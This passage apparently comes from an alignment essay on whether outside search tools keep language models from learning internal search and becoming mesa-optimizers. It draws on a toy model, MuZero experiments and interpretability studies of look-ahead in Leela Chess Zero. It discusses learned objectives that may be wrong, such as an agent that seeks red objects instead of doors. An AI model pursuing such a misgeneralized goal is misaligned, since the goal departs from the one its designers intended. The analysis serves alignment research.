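But every other value of $x$ up to 10 is enough as well, so the reward no longer favors either models that search or models that don't. Other pressures then determine which kind training produces. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for compact models to favor mesa-optimizers, since a general search procedure can be much shorter than a long list of habits. They expect a penalty on computing time to have the opposite effect.

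Outcome-only reward has such a ceiling, because a problem that every attempt solves provides no training signal. Developers can respond by training on harder problems. If these take 14 bits, a model with the 2-bit tool needs an $x$ of at least 2.76, as it did before it had the tool.

Outside search may also contribute more or less depending on how well the model searches internally. Then $y$ is a function of $x$, and the total peaks where

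$$f'(x) = N\,\bigl(1 + y'(x)\bigr)$$

Here $f'(x)$ is the training cost of slightly more internal search, and $y'(x)$ is the resulting change in what the tool contributes. If internal search makes the tool less useful, $y'$ is negative, the tool is a substitute and the best $x$ falls. If internal search makes the tool more useful, $y'$ is positive, the tool is a complement and the best $x$ rises. With the same numbers as before:

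| Outside search | $y$ | Best $x$ | Bits from the tool | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Constant | 2 | 5 | 2 | 14.5 |
| Substitute | $4 - 0.4x$ | 3 | 2.8 | 14.9 |
| Complement | $0.4x$ | 7 | 2.8 | 14.9 |

In the last two rows, the tools contribute equally and the systems perform equally well, but one model does more than twice as much internal search as the other, so benchmark scores with the tool available couldn't reveal the difference.

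### What makes a tool a substitute

A tool can substitute for internal search when it finishes the search regardless of what the model already knows. The program for the game of 24 tries all 7,680 expressions, so a model would gain nothing by considering a few hundred of them first. A solver is similar if the problem is small enough for it to finish.

Most interesting searches are too large to finish, so the tool needs guidance about where to look. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, give an example from MuZero, a DeepMind program that combines a neural network with tree search. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, the researchers replaced the tree search with one that tries every action in turn and relies on the network's estimates of the resulting positions. MuZero then did much worse than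 with no search at all. The network's estimates were probably least accurate for actions MuZero would rarely choose, and the unguided search considered those actions too. MuZero's ordinary search mostly avoids them because the network guides it.

Outside search of this kind rewards a model for good suggestions, so it complements whatever produces them. That could be internal search or a large stock of learned rules of thumb.

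### Predicting a search and consulting one

Chess is a good test of the argument because designers have built search into chess programs for decades. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that MuZero extends, uses a network that outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The tree search visits moves that have a high probability or have led to positions with good values, and the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

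The search also serves as the network's teacher. If it visits move $m$ a total of $n_m$ times out of $n$, and the policy gives that move the probability $\pi(m)$, training reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n} \log \pi(m)$$

Suppose a queen sacrifice looks terrible at first but wins by force, and the search gives it 80 of 100 visits. If the network's policy gives the move a probability of 5%, the move adds 2.4 to the loss. At 80%, it would add only 0.18. The network has to produce these probabilities from the position alone, before any search, so training rewards it for predicting what the search would find. Looking ahead internally is one way to do that.

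*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced MuZero, describes a similar training objective, in which the network learns to match the improved estimates the search produces.

Unlike a network trained to predict a search, a language model that consults a search tool receives the result before it answers, and because of the loss mask, it usually doesn't have to predict that result. It only needs to learn when to call the tool, what to ask and how to use the reply. In the toy model, $y$ counts toward the score of a model that consults a search but not of a network that has to predict one. The example Hubinger and colleagues chose is therefore awkward for their argument, because the usual way of training a network for tree search pushes it to internalize what the search does.

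Hamrick and colleagues measured how much of the search's benefit the network absorbs. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including video games, robot control, Sokoban and Go on a small board. On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the full program 100:

| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, apart from looking one step ahead in training | 46.7 |
| To set training targets | 68.5 |
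| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and to choose actions in the test | 100 |

The version that scored 90.3 acted without search in the test, so most of the benefit was already in the weights. In most tasks, search during the test added little, but it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, a task that requires swinging a two-part pendulum upright.

These scores don't show that the network learned to search. When Hamrick and colleagues limited the search to two steps ahead during training, the networks still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares such networks to a grandmaster who has one second to choose a move and relies on intuition shaped by years of slower, more explicit search.

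### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

To find out whether a chess network looks ahead, researchers have to examine its activity. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. They switched off its tree search and studied the policy network alone, which has 15 layers and 109 million weights. Choosing each move in a single forward pass, the network reached a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. (This version learned from search results that an earlier network had produced, which amounts to much the same training objective.)

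"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses 22,500 puzzles that the Leela network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela chose the knight move only because such sacrifices often work, its internal activity at h4 shouldn't matter much to that choice.

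Leela treats each of the 64 squares like a token, so Jenner and colleagues could patch the activity at one square at a time. They took the replacement activity from slightly altered positions, choosing alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Patching the third move's destination in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

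An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. The network has about 1.5 million attention values, and setting only the one for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

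Leela therefore learned to use information about future moves even though its designers had given it a powerful search. This refutes a strong version of the hard-coding argument, which holds that outside search is enough to prevent such learning. However, the puzzles were unusually hard, and most began with a sacrifice that the opponent immediately recaptured on the same square. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

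### From look-ahead to search

Search, as Hubinger and colleagues use the term, has to consider several options, so looking ahead along one line of play isn't enough. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether Leela compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines 609 positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the destination of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the later moves of both lines seem to influence the choice. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was faint, but couldn't determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

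Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the computation behind each candidate move in a newer Leela network and found that it runs along largely parallel pathways. In one position with a checkmate in one move, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and another pawn capture 35.8%. They attribute the mating move's lower probability to excessive weight on defending a pawn. Any search that looked one move ahead and recognized checkmate would have chosen the mating move.

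*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. It reports the same failure in 8,648 puzzles, where some middle layer had the solution but the final output was wrong. Leela showed similar signs of look-ahead in these puzzles and in those it solves, but its late layers increasingly favored safe play, and its final choice was a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

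When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so the training objective did not cause these errors. In 97.0% of cases, the network's own value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. Comparing those values would nearly always have ruled out the network's choice, so Leela's policy does not reliably make even this simple comparison. The policy seems to mix look-ahead with habits that can override it, which only partly fits the description of a mesa-optimizer.

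With enough tree search, the engine finds the solutions to these puzzles, but it needs more search than it would if it took its suggestions from the second-to-last layer, which more often still ranks the right move first. Outside search can therefore complement internal search when there is little time and good suggestions are needed, and be more of a substitute when there is time to correct bad ones.

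None of these studies compares Leela with a network trained only to consult a search. Researchers could make that comparison by training two networks of the same size, one to predict visit counts and the other by reinforcement learning on the results of the whole engine with search running. If the hard-coding argument is right, patching future moves should have less effect in the second network. That result would also require the tree search to be, on balance, a substitute for internal search, and the toy model gives no reason to assume it is.

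### Does strong performance need internal search?

The argument matters only if training would otherwise produce internal search. Hubinger and colleagues thought this plausible for chess. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. Shah expected AlphaZero to play very well without its tree search and to keep improving with a larger network. Shah argued that, given enough capacity and training, a very large collection of heuristics could support any level of play. Shah also pointed out that AlphaZero's search has access to the exact rules of the game. In the video games Dota and StarCraft, where the programs had no perfect simulator, developers had reached strong play without that kind of search.

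Hubinger replied that AlphaZero without tree search was very good but not superhuman, roughly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster. He suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match AlphaZero with tree search. He saw this as a matter of degree, since heuristics work well in a diverse environment and search keeps improving on them. Shah answered that a larger network might even stop searching, because it would have room for enough heuristics.

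The later work on Leela partly supports both Hubinger and Shah. Hubinger was right to suspect that such networks do something like look-ahead. But Leela's final layer, where much of the overriding happens, also raises the network's tournament rating from 1,670 to 2,268. The overriding that makes Leela fail some puzzles may well improve its ordinary play, as Shah would expect.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* also contains a counterexample to the claim that heuristics are always enough. Two players take turns adding A or B to a string, and a cryptographic function scrambles the string after each turn. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 in binary after ten turns. The scrambling leaves no visible pattern to learn, so there seems to be no better method than trying all 1,024 ways the game can go. Shah replied that the claim was about realistic tasks, but admitted to having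 no definition of those yet. A model with Python could check every line of play with a short program, so training it with Python would put little pressure on it to learn to search internally.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* gives a reason to side with Shah. The shortest program for a problem is often an explicit search, because a search takes few lines to write and can run for as long as necessary. Gradient descent instead optimizes for the best approximate solution within a fixed number of layers and amount of memory, and under those limits a loose collection of heuristics may do better than explicit search.

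Shah doubted only some kinds of learned optimizer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he estimates a roughly 70% chance that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer if developers built it within two decades using essentially current techniques. His reason concerns learning rather than game playing. He argues that gradient descent is simple and inefficient, so a system capable of sophisticated learning would need a better learning procedure, which training would have to produce inside the model.

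### The objective stays in the weights

Even if an outside tool does all the searching, the model still decides what to search for, and its objective may be mistaken. For example, if the agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors writes a route-finding program whose goal is the nearest red object, the program will efficiently find routes to the wrong goal.

Outside search makes such an error easier to notice because the goal is written in the program. Hubinger and colleagues see a related advantage in hard-coded optimization, since designers can then specify the objective or train a model to predict it. They add that the objective may still be wrong in situations unlike the training data. Someone reading the program also can't tell from it why the model chose that goal, or whether the model compared several plans before writing the program.

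Tools may also widen the range of tasks that developers train a model on, which means a larger $N$ in the toy model. If the number of situations rises from 10 to 14 and the tool contributes a constant amount, the best $x$ rises from 5 to 7. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the opposite, restricting each system to a narrow task.

### More steps and more memory

A tool can make internal search easier to learn as well as less necessary. Hubinger and colleagues expect that the ability to save and recall information favors mesa-optimizers. A model that can store intermediate results has more time to complete a computation, so it can run a procedure too long for one forward pass. Hubinger and colleagues give recurrent neural networks, which pass information from one step to the next, as a simple example.

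A language model that alternates between writing and tool calls has the same advantage. It can propose a plan, run a program to test it, store the score and propose a better plan. Python executes each test, but the model has learned the loop of generating and comparing plans, which makes it an optimizer over many forward passes. In the toy model, this reduces the training that search requires. If that amount falls from $x^2$ to $x^2/2$, the best $x$ doubles from 5 to 10.

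Written reasoning already provides extra steps and memory, so tools are only partly responsible for this effect. But tools make the stored results more reliable and let the model keep files that outlast its context. Much of a search run this way is recorded in the text and tool calls. The developer can also limit the number of calls, a more direct control than anyone has over a network's layers.

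### Tools that don't search

The hard-coding argument applies only to the kind of optimization a tool performs. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained small Transformers to continue simple sequences and found that the networks set up a learning objective within the forward pass and improved their predictions by a method resembling gradient descent. This optimization has nothing to do with planning, and a route planner or chess engine wouldn't replace it, because the network uses it to learn from the text it is given.

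A calculator doesn't take over any search, so a model that loses its multiplication skills hasn't become less of an optimizer. The experiments on arithmetic and images show at most that a model can fail to learn what a tool supplies when the model consults it, as happened with the spatial tools. No one has tested whether the same holds for search. A calculator might even free more of a network's capacity for strategy, such as finding promising expressions in Countdown.
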